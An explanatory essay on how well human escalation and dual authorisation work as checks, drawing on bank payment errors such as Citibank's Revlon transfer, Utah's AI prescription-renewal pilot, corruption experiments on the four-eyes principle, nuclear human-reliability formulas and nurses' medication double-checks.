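# Human escalation and dual authorisation as checks on automated decisions: how well they work

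## What are escalation and dual authorisation meant to do?

Human escalation means sending a case from an automated system to a person for decision. Dual authorisation, also called the four-eyes principle, requires two people to approve an action before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, insurers and welfare offices use one or both, usually because a machine handles more cases than staff could read or because one wrong action would be expensive. Software companies apply the same ideas to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In some fields, the law requires a person to take part in the decision.

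Both safeguards require a reviewer to approve, refuse or change what a system or a colleague proposes before it takes effect. How much the reviewer adds depends on who decides first, what the reviewer can see, and how much effort it takes to refuse. These factors vary a good deal between fields, as the examples of a payment and a prescription show.

### A payment

Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, gives the example of a bank clerk who has to send $100,000 for a customer and types $1,000,000. The clerk is the maker, who enters the transaction, and a checker must then confirm it. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter on the security of payment systems, banks usually have one person enter a Swift payment, a second check it and a third authorise it. Anderson still counts this as dual authorisation because the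 checker can alter the payee and the amount, so a dishonest checker and a dishonest authoriser would not need a third accomplice.

A checker who compares the screen with the customer's instruction will see the extra zero, but in Swift's example the error gets past the bank's checker. Software may then catch it. Swift sells a service that screens outgoing payments in real time and, depending on the bank's rules, blocks an outlier or raises an alert before release. The alert is an escalation because a person then has to decide. Large payments also need people further along the chain to make the money available. On the next business day, staff compare the bank's transactions with its statements, which should reveal a bogus payment that everyone missed, though the money may be gone by then.

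Companies that pay through a bank's website have a simpler version of dual authorisation. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes the one offered by the American bank Citi, in which the maker creates a payment, the system passes it to a pool of checkers, and one of them releases it from a separate device. The company chooses which types and sizes of payment need a checker, and one person can approve the rest. Another Citi platform allows up to nine levels of approval for payments but requires dual authorisation for changes to user profiles and entitlements. This requirement is sensible because anyone who could change the list of approvers alone could get round every other approval.

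### A prescription

In a hospital, a person usually decides first and software checks the decision. Suppose a doctor orders lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for a patient who already takes spironolactone. Together the two drugs can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, and the prescribing software has a rule for the pair. In the system studied in *Reducing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019), the warning opened in a new window when the doctor tried to sign the orders. The doctor had to respond, but could do so by clicking "Override". If one drug set off several warnings, such as one about an allergy and another about an interaction, they appeared in the same window in identical type and colour, so the layout did not show which one was serious.

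In an alert override, a clinician dismisses a computer warning and the order goes ahead. Some alternatives to overriding take more work than others. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of an emergency department, distinguishes warnings about dose or route, which a doctor can resolve by adjusting the order, from warnings about interactions or duplicates, which a doctor can resolve only by choosing a different drug.

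Hospitals can also set how hard it is for a doctor to proceed with an order. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement, while a hard stop blocks the order unless the doctor does something substantial, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes two gentler devices: a passive alert, which the prescriber can ignore without responding, and a pre-filled default, such as a three-day supply of opioids.

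Some months later the lisinopril runs out. If the patient lives in Utah, an AI may now decide whether to renew it. Since January 2026 the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including lisinopril. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label and checks a national prescription database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, then either approves the renewal or escalates. It also escalates if information conflicts or the case's complexity passes a preset threshold.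 The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to a physician.

Physician review of the approvals becomes lighter over the pilot's three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, October 2026).

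### Three arrangements, and two ways round

The Utah plan starts with one arrangement and ends with another. At the start a person approves every action. Every machine error passes in front of somebody, but the reading grows as fast as the machine's output, and most of it is sound. By the end a person sees only escalated cases, apart from the monthly sample. The system decides alone until a score for risk or uncertainty reaches the escalation threshold, so physicians spend their time on doubtful requests, and an error that the software scores as safe reaches the patient without anyone having looked. (The review of all decisions in the middle phase can show how good the machine is. It comes too late to stop a renewal.)

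Dual authorisation, the third arrangement, requires two people to approve a decision. It does not need a score, and an organisation can add it to either of the other arrangements. It takes two people's time, and it adds little if the second person repeats the first one's reasoning from the same screen.

Whether a person checks the computer or the computer checks a person matters as much as the number of people involved. In hospital prescribing, the computer warns clinicians about their own decisions, whereas in escalation a person checks a decision the computer made or would have made. Yet the easy response is much the same in both cases, a click after which the action usually goes ahead, with hard stops the main exception.

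Override and reversal rates are easy to misread because they count opposite actions. An alert override dismisses an automated warning and lets the order through, while a reversal is a reviewer's decision to change or refuse what an automated system proposed. Default approval means approving without examining the case enough to notice a reason to refuse. A doctor who does this will have a very high rate of alert overrides but hardly any reversals of AI renewals. Neither rate proves default approval by itself, since the warnings may have been pointless or the renewals fine.

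### Which failures they are for

Dual authorisation comes from bookkeeping, where it was first used to guard against fraud by employees. Anderson writes that when medieval trading firms grew too large for the owner's family to supervise, they had to hire outside managers, and double-entry bookkeeping developed to control this risk. Each transaction goes into two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so most frauds needed an accomplice. Merchants in Cairo kept records of this kind in the twelfth century. The same rule was later applied to computer systems. An IBM manual, *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963), applied the separation of duties both inside and outside the data-processing department, and the banks that founded Swift in the 1970s needed a system that could enforce dual authorisation and leave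 a trail for auditors.

Accountants have always used dual authorisation selectively. Anderson contrasts it with functional separation, in which different people do different jobs on the same transaction. In corporate purchasing, one clerk raises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third matches the invoice against both. He recommends extra effort on prevention, perhaps with two signatures, where a loss would be discovered late and be hard to recover. His example is a bank's guarantee of someone else's loan, because nobody notices a forged guarantee until the borrower defaults. Cashiers can easily take banknotes, so banks rely on detection and count the cash every day.

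Banks now expect the checker to catch more than theft by staff. Kayhan's list also includes typing errors, scams and stolen passwords, which the checker has to guard against in different ways. Anyone who looks at the original instruction can see a slip like the extra zero. It is harder to catch a payment that the maker wrongly believes is correct. If a fake email has convinced the maker that a supplier has changed its bank account, the payment will match the email, and the checker has to doubt the email or telephone the supplier. Against an outsider with one stolen password, the rule itself provides much of the protection, since the thief cannot release the payment without a second account or a careless checker. Thieves have adapted to this, and Anderson describes frauds in which they took over two clerks' computers, which is simpler than corrupting two clerks. An insider still needs an accomplice,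 or a colleague who approves by default.

Machine error is the newest item, and escalation is the safeguard most directly aimed at it. But the machine's own score, or a rule written beforehand, selects the cases that people see. If software misreads a dose on a photographed label and scores the reading as certain, no confidence threshold will send the case to a physician. Utah's database query, pharmacists and monthly sample matter because none of them depends on the software scoring its own decision as uncertain.

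Escalation can also stop fraud that gets past the approvals. In February 2016 thieves used stolen staff credentials to send payment orders from the central bank of Bangladesh to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. Four payments worth $81 million went to the Philippines. According to Anderson, the Federal Reserve flagged another 30, worth $851 million, for manual review and did not send them.

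### Counting what a check catches

Three terms are enough to start measuring whether a check works. The base rate is the share of bad cases among the cases a reviewer sees. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the reviewer stops. A false alarm is a warning or escalation about a case that turns out to be sound. The table shows what happens to 1,000 invented payments, 20 of them bad, in a system that escalates 114 to a person.

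| | Escalated, reviewer refuses | Escalated, reviewer approves | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 5 | 93 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 17 | 97 | 886 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops 12 of the 20 bad payments, a detection rate of 60%. The rate would be 75% if it counted only the 16 bad payments that reached the reviewer, so readers of any published rate need to know which cases it leaves out. The reviewer also wrongly refuses five of the 98 false alarms. The base rate, meaning the share of reviewed payments that are bad, is 14% (16 of 114). It would have been 2% if the reviewer had seen all 1,000 payments.

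When the base rate is low, overall accuracy hardly distinguishes a reviewer who checks the payments from one who does nothing. Someone who approved all 1,000 payments unread would be right 98% of the time, with a detection rate of zero. The system in the table, whose reviewer does check them, reaches the right result in 987 cases, or 98.7%.

Agreement rates, which are often what gets published, have the same weakness. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. These results are encouraging, but calculating a detection rate would require a count of the bad renewals among those the AI proposed. The reviewers were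 also Doctronic's own physicians, Fierce Healthcare reported, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a question, the answer would be missing from their file too. The state has begun an independent review.

In the same results, the AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Raising the escalation threshold would spare some patients a delay, but it would also let through any bad renewals that score just under the new threshold. The rate of overly cautious escalations doesn't measure how many such renewals there are.

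A check is meaningful if it stops bad cases that would otherwise have gone through, without causing too much delay or refusing too many sound cases. In the table, the reviewer stops 12 such bad payments, assuming nothing later in the chain would have caught them, but also refuses five sound payments and holds up 93. Most banks would gladly accept that trade-off for irreversible million-dollar transfers, but probably not for small card purchases.

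## Does a second approver stop mistaken and fraudulent payments?

On 11 August 2020 Citibank sent roughly $894 million to lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, when it had meant to send about $7.8 million. Three people had approved the transaction. Some of the lenders kept the money, and Citibank sued. The 2021 judgment by Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan describes what each approver did, in detail that is rarely public when an approval fails.

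### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank was the agent for a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan that Revlon took out in 2016, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. Five lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon wanted to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up. The principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, was not due for another three years. According to the law firm Vinson & Elkins in *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not…*, the bank's loan software had no direct way to pay the interest early. Staff had to enter the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan and then manually divert the principal to an internal "wash" account so that it never left the bank.

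Citibank used three people, one more than dual authorisation requires. A maker entered the transaction, a checker reviewed it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". He filled in only "principal". Citibank's manual listed all three fields, but the maker and both reviewers believed that the principal field was enough, so the reviewers saw nothing wrong with the entry.

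The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm, but the warning didn't include the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, a correct entry would presumably have produced the same warning. Nobody could tell from it whether $7.8 million or more than a hundred times that amount was about to go out.

A fourth approver with the same belief about the fields would have approved the payment too. A warning that stated the amount would probably have stopped it. Comparing what Revlon had paid in with what the bank was about to pay out might also have stopped it, and wouldn't have required knowing what the three fields did. Revlon had sent nothing to cover the principal and, as Vinson & Elkins point out, almost $900 million of the money was Citibank's own.

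Citibank asked for the money back the next day. Managers controlling about half of it agreed, and the others refused, which left about $500 million in dispute. New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but it makes an exception for a creditor who is paid a debt without knowing the payment was a mistake. The district court applied the exception and let the lenders keep the money.

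In September 2022, two years after the payment, the federal appeals court for New York reversed that judgment and found that Citibank was entitled to its money. A month later it refused to rehear the case. The court held that the exception did not cover a debt that was not yet due, and that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that a prudent investor would have asked questions. Revlon had not given the notice of early repayment that the contract required, and the lenders thought it was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. The loan was also trading at 20–30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought it back for far less than it appeared to be paying.

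While the appeal was pending, banks and lenders began adding clauses to loan contracts that require recipients to return mistaken payments. These clauses reduce the cost of a mistake that approvers miss, which may be worth more to a bank than another approver, but they don't make anyone more likely to notice the mistake in time.

### A credit of $81 trillion

Citi made another large error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, an article based on reporting by the Financial Times. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second employee assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes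 after the payment had posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later.

The first two employees had the transaction to read, but the third caught the error from account balances, which such an error would distort even if nobody had read the transaction properly. The failure also differed from the Revlon payment in 2020, when Citibank's reviewers looked at the entry and misunderstood it. Anyone who read $81 trillion would probably have seen that it was wrong, so the 2024 case looks more like default approval, although a badly designed screen might also explain it.

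Citi was not close to losing $81 trillion. The bank did not confirm the amount, but a spokesperson told Estrada that a payment of that size could not have gone through, that the error was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving. This defence is fair, and it means the bank did not depend on its second approver in this case. A smaller error would be more worrying, because if the employee had typed $2.8 million, the amount might have passed an automatic limit and changed the balances much less.

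Checking balances after a payment posts also works much better for entries inside a bank than for money that has left it. Citibank discovered the Revlon error within a day but had to go to court to get much of the money back. A day is often too late to recover a transfer to a stranger's account abroad.

### One stolen login, or one dishonest employee

Dual authorisation works best against a thief who controls only one of the two approvals. Choice Escrow, a small Missouri company that held clients' money during property sales, opened an account with BancorpSouth in 2009. The bank offered dual control, which required two people with separate user names and passwords to complete a transfer. ALTA's *Court Rules Against Title Company in Cyber Crime Case* (2013) reports that Choice Escrow declined it twice because a single approval was more convenient and the employee who handled transfers was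 alone in the office. Hackers then stole one user name and password and sent $440,000 to a company's bank account in Cyprus in a single transfer, according to Krebs's *Missouri Court Rules Against $440,000 Cyberheist Victim* (2013).

Choice Escrow sued the bank, arguing that the bank's security procedures were not commercially reasonable. It pointed out that the most secure option for online payments relied mainly on dual control. The district court rejected the argument in 2013, largely because the company had turned down dual control. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit also ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). The judges considered passwords, daily transfer limits, device authentication and dual control as a package, according to Justia's summary of the case (2014). They found that the package was commercially reasonable and that the bank had accepted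 the payment order in good faith, so the loss stayed with Choice Escrow.

The ruling decided who had to bear the loss, which did not require proof that dual control would have prevented the theft. It probably would have, since the thieves had one person's credentials and the bank would have required two. The case is therefore better evidence for separate logins than for careful checking. Requiring a second login would have blocked the transfer even if the second approver had been on holiday. But if she had been at work and routinely approved whatever appeared, the thieves could have entered the payment and waited for her to release it.

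Choice Escrow had an understandable reason for declining dual control. In an office with one employee, the obvious way to comply is to give her both logins, and a thief who has taken over her computer may then obtain both. A second person elsewhere, approving on another device, would give real protection, but a small firm has to find that person and wait for them every time it closes a sale. After the ruling, a customer who refuses dual control for convenience has to weigh the time saved against the chance of bearing the whole loss.

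Like a thief with one login, a dishonest employee needs a second person's approval to make a payment. Looking for an accomplice is risky, because the colleague she approaches may report her. The rule may therefore deter some employees from attempting fraud, a benefit that would not appear in records of refused payments.

### Two approvers with the same false instruction

Dual authorisation gives much less protection when the instruction itself is false, as with the fake email about a supplier's new bank account. The maker and the checker can both follow the procedure, each using their own password, and still pay a thief.

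This fraud resembles the Revlon payment, except that a criminal creates the false belief. In both cases, the second approver checks the entry against something that already contains the mistake. Calling the supplier helps only if the checker uses a phone number the company had before the email arrived, because a number from the email would reach the criminal.

For the same reason, the number of approvals a company requires is a poor measure of its protection against this kind of fraud. One clerk who phones to check is better placed to catch it than nine people who all rely on the same email. The nine may also be less likely to phone, if each assumes that somebody else has, though neither Citi's failures nor the Choice Escrow case can show how often that happens.

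### What happens when both approvers can profit

Collusion is harder to study because people who succeed at it keep quiet, so economists have studied it with laboratory games in which volunteers can earn money by taking bribes. The four-eyes principle performed worse in these games than one might expect.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, divided 192 participants in Munich into clients and officials, although the instructions used neutral words. Clients faced the same officials for all ten rounds. In each round a client had 12 units of play money, worth five cents each, and could offer any number as a bribe. The experimenter tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted kept the tripled amount and then decided whether to do the client a favour.

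The favour gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. In most sessions other participants stood in for the public, and in two a donation to Doctors Without Borders did. Corruption could succeed only if the client and the official came to trust each other, because a purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing, since the favour cost money, and a client who foresaw this would never pay.

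In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answer and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the answer against corruption stood, so either official could veto corruption.

With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, the share rose to 47% when each official received the full tripled bribe and to 42% when they had to split it. If each member of a pair had decided independently and been as willing as an official acting alone, the share would have fallen to about 6%.

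Schikora also examined how the pairs reached their decisions. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about the favour in 32% of transactions, and 73% of these disagreements still ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, they disagreed in 39% of transactions, and 53% of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. The official with the veto usually gave in. The officials' messages were mostly about how to earn more over the remaining rounds. Only about 12% of statements mentioned the harm to others, and a message in favour of keeping the client happy usually followed.

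Pairs were less likely than single officials to reward small bribes but more likely to reward large ones, which taught clients to offer more. In Schikora's statistical model, the chance of a corrupt deal after an offer of 2 units was about 15% for a single official and 7–9% for a pair. After an offer of 8 units, it was 52–56% for a single official and 70–72% for a pair. Some officials wrote to their partners suggesting that they withhold the favour so that the client would pay more next time.

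The game's result is less alarming for banks because an official who refused the favour at the last stage was not being honest. Both officials had already accepted the bribe and would keep it. Some of the increase in corruption therefore came from pairs being more reliable partners for a briber than individuals were. This is more relevant to a maker and checker who have worked together for years and have a regular arrangement with a crooked supplier than to a checker who has taken no money and comes across one suspicious payment.

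Other experiments with different rules produced different results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany, and had groups on both the paying and the receiving side. The sample was 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai, according to the dataset *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015). Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries and in both roles, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

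Two studies from 2019 are more favourable. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the bribers, two of whom had to agree before paying a bribe. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule significantly reduced corruption, which they attributed to uncertainty. The benefit disappeared when they added a go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

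Communication may explain much of the disagreement. Schikora's pairs could exchange messages and the groups of Bühren and colleagues could talk, while the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game could not communicate. Horten (2018) tested this in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper with 177 participants. They played for snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a sheet of blank paper for each successful bribe. The paper deserves less weight than the published experiments, but its design isolates the effect of communication. In every group two officials had to accept a bribe for it to succeed, and in some groups they could first chat for 30 seconds.

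Chatting hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe. Officials accepted 50% of bribes without a chat and 52% with one. But chatting made the two officials agree more often. The share of bribes that both accepted rose from 25% to 41%, and the share that both rejected rose from 25% to 38%. When one refusal can stop a deal, more agreement helps the briber. Without a chat, the officials disagreed on half of all bribes, and all of those bribes failed.

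Most of these games used students, and people who work under the four-eyes principle may behave differently. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, recruited 186 finance professionals from several EU countries, most of them in portfolio management or sales, along with 222 students from Innsbruck. Each could take any share, in steps of 10%, of the money belonging to 16 other people. A professional who took everything could gain up to €300 on top of their own money, although the researchers paid only one participant in 16. Everyone decided once alone and once in a pair, where the two had to agree on a figure by text chat.

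The professionals took an average of 64.1% when deciding alone and 66.6% in pairs. The students took 69.0% alone and 68.7% in pairs. Bachler and colleagues then analysed the data in 960 ways, varying the statistical model, the control variables and the treatment of unusually fast or slow participants, and deciding in pairs made no significant difference in any of them. This is discouraging for people who hope that a colleague's presence encourages restraint, and the use of professionals makes the result harder to dismiss. However, the experiment did not test a veto, because the pair had to agree on a figure and no rule made the more honest member's choice prevail.

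All of these games, including the one with finance professionals, gave both decision-makers a share of the gain. A bank's checker ordinarily earns nothing by approving a fraudulent payment, so a dishonest maker must first find a colleague who can be tempted and make an offer without getting caught. The experiments skip this step, and its difficulty probably provides much of dual authorisation's protection against insiders. They are better evidence about what happens once both approvers have something to gain.

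They also suggest ways to make collusion harder. If the system sends each payment to a pool of checkers, as Citi's online service for companies does, the maker cannot be sure whom to bribe. A rule against discussing a payment before the second decision would make collusion harder still, but a checker who can't question the maker also loses the easiest way to clear up an honest mistake. A company could let the checker record a first answer alone and ask questions afterwards. This would not be enough if the checker could then be persuaded to change that answer, as most of Schikora's dissenting officials were.

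### Why the cases do not give a success rate

Payments that a second approver refused do not normally lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper article, which is how these three cases became known. The Revlon findings are public because some lenders refused to return the money. If all of them had returned it, as the managers of about half of it did, there would have been no trial and probably no published account of the three fields. The Choice Escrow theft became a precedent because the customer sued. The Financial Times reported the $81 trillion credit of April 2024 in February 2025.

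A collection of such cases can therefore show how dual authorisation fails, but a detection rate also requires the number of bad payments that it stopped. Even the more systematic figures lack that number. Estrada reports that Citi had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024. A near miss is a case in which a bank credits a customer with the wrong amount but can recover the money. The figure doesn't include the errors of that size that Citi's checkers refused. Ten near misses would suggest a much higher detection rate if the checkers had refused a thousand such errors than if they had refused two.

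Banks have some of the missing information, since a payment system can record every refusal by a checker. But a count of refusals would mix serious errors with missing references and payments that the maker only had to re-enter. Someone would have to sort the refusals by cause and amount, then add the bad payments that were discovered later. Researchers could instead compare firms that use dual authorisation with firms that don't, but a firm that accepts the inconvenience is likely to be more careful in other ways too.

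## When does a second check add protection?

A second check stops an honest mistake only if the second person notices what the first missed, which depends heavily on how independently they work. Banks rarely publish how many errors their checkers stop, but nuclear engineers have estimated the figure for their own plants, and researchers have watched nurses check thousands of doses of medicine.

Suppose one payment entry in 100 is wrong, and each checker misses 10% of errors and works independently of the maker and the other checkers. One entry in 1,000 is still wrong after one check, one in 10,000 after two and one in 100,000 after three. These figures hold only if each checker is as good at catching the errors that earlier people missed as at catching errors in general. Colleagues often aren't, because they had the same training, read the same screen and trust each other.

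### How dependence weakens a checker

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident face this problem because multiplying several small chances of human error soon gives a number too small to believe. A standard reference is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), usually called THERP after its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. In the formulas below, N is the checker's basic miss rate, the share of errors the checker would miss when working independently.

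| Dependence on the maker | Checker's miss rate | Miss rate if N is 10% | Errors left in 10,000 entries, if 100 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

In the three middle formulas, low dependence moves the miss rate a twentieth of the way from N to 100%, moderate dependence a seventh and high dependence half. A better checker therefore hardly helps when dependence is high. If training cut N from 10% to 1%, an independent checker would miss a tenth as many errors as before, but a highly dependent one would still miss 50.5% of errors, down from 55%.

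Sandia's analysts chose these numbers by judgement rather than measurement. In a 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, they explain that they tried a logarithmic scale but dropped it because it made double errors look too rare. They also dropped a version that put low dependence a quarter of the way to certain failure, because the jump from zero dependence was too large. They settled on values that gave believable answers and called them "interim". Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that engineers have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Idaho National Laboratory teaches the same formulas in SPAR-H, a simpler method published in 2005.

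Yang and Park have started to replace the judgements with data from students who operated a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, dependence moved the second action's failure rate 20% to 100% of the way to certain failure, which is more than the handbook assumes for low or moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a colleague would check the student's work.

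The NRC draft uses a tax return to show what raises or lowers dependence. A man who adds up a column of figures, then adds it again from the top, will probably repeat any mistake, so the draft assumes high dependence. If he adds from the bottom the second time, it assumes low dependence rather than none, because he could still read a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and redoes the sums without looking at the first set, the two sets are practically independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day. And if he gives a tax firm a false but believable record of his expenses, the firm will repeat the error however good its arithmetic is.

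So one person can check for some errors fairly independently, but several people can all miss other errors if they share a mistaken belief, as the approvers of the Revlon payment did.

The draft also estimates what share of errors a checker in a nuclear plant would miss. The estimate is 20% for routine checking without a checklist and 10% with one. It falls to 5% for an unusual request, such as checking a novice's work, because a break in routine makes people more alert. It is 1% when the checker takes a separate measurement. Sandia's analysts had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production.

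The draft estimates a 50% miss rate for a second checker in routine work and assumes that a third adds no protection. It cites an experiment in which experienced inspectors from an electronics plant found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15% on each of the next two, or 75% altogether. Three independent inspections, each with a 45% detection rate, would have found about 83%. Later inspections found much less, and those after the sixth found almost nothing, although some defects presumably remained. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so the fourth or fifth approver of an ordinary payment may well do worse.

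### Double-checks on children's wards

Children's hospitals have required double-checks of medicines for decades. Children are at particular risk of medication errors, partly because staff must calculate many doses from the child's weight. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original information without knowing the first nurse's answer, for example by reading the prescription and calculating the volume herself. In a primed check, she has already seen or heard the answer, perhaps because her colleague has held up a syringe and told her what is in it.

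*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on these checks. Observers watched 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. Someone who did not know how the dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patient's medical record to identify errors.

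The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check of 36 of these (1.0%) and a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%). The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Compliance was high, at 93.5%, only if primed checks are counted.

Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors in this group (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with a double-check. The result for the potential severity of errors was similar (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.15).

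The interval is consistent with anything from a useful reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to a small increase. It would probably be narrower if more than 231 doses had gone without a full check. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. The disappointing result applies to primed checks, but those were nearly all that the hospital was getting, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

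Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 (26.3%). Among these 1,577 doses, double-checking was associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95) and less serious errors (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.57 to 0.99).

The nurses in the Australian study decided which doses to give an optional check, so the checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that affected errors. The results therefore may not mean that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. According to the summary of the study in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nurses were more likely to make an optional check if they had less than two years' experience, were not multitasking, were using paper charts, or were giving the drug after 6 pm or by a route other than the mouth.

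Some of these differences would make the check look better than it was. A nurse doing one thing at a time, for example, probably makes fewer mistakes with or without a colleague. Other differences may have hidden part of the benefit, since inexperienced nurses and injections probably bring more errors. Westbrook and colleagues used a regression with several variables, which can adjust for differences the observers recorded but not for those they did not see, such as a nurse taking particular care with one child.

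A voluntary check could also be better because a nurse who asks for help when she is unsure of a dose gives her colleague a reason to look at it properly. Sandia's analysts used the same reasoning when they halved the miss rate for unusual requests. The study can't separate this explanation from the others. It also doesn't firmly establish that optional checks did better than compulsory ones, because the two confidence intervals mostly overlap.

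Other research is inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking affected harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Most of the research therefore cannot show whether double-checking is ineffective or hospitals have hardly tried it.

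### Why the second nurse hears the answer first

Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and 230 hours of observation in three English children's units. Most medicines there officially needed an independent second check, but the observer saw very few completed. Instead, the nurses talked each other through the task. One nurse said a colleague would show her the bottle and say "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and she would answer yes or no.

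The units required two registered nurses to sign for a dose, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. There were too few nurses and too little time for anything slower. Some nurses also considered an independent check pointless when they knew the drug and the child and had given the same dose for several shifts. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

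She was probably right about most doses. Her argument fails if Wednesday's dose was wrong or the child's condition has changed since. But a nurse who has repeated the same check many times without finding anything has learned that errors are rare. The rules didn't help her tell risky doses from safe ones. One nurse pointed out that a salbutamol inhaler needed a single check, while the same inhaler with a yellow spacer attached needed two.

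Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles elsewhere, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free second nurse. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking rule at least 90% of the time for 11 of the 15 steps in giving a drug, but they calculated the dose independently only 30% of the time. A second calculation could catch an error that reading the label would not. A hospital that reported only the average across the 15 steps would show good compliance despite this gap.

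The review also found four studies of ways to improve compliance, such as training, reminders and auditing with barcodes. The studies reported improvements, but Zhao and colleagues consider the evaluations limited and inconsistent. More signatures would also be a poor result if the extra checks were primed.

### Two people watching one machine

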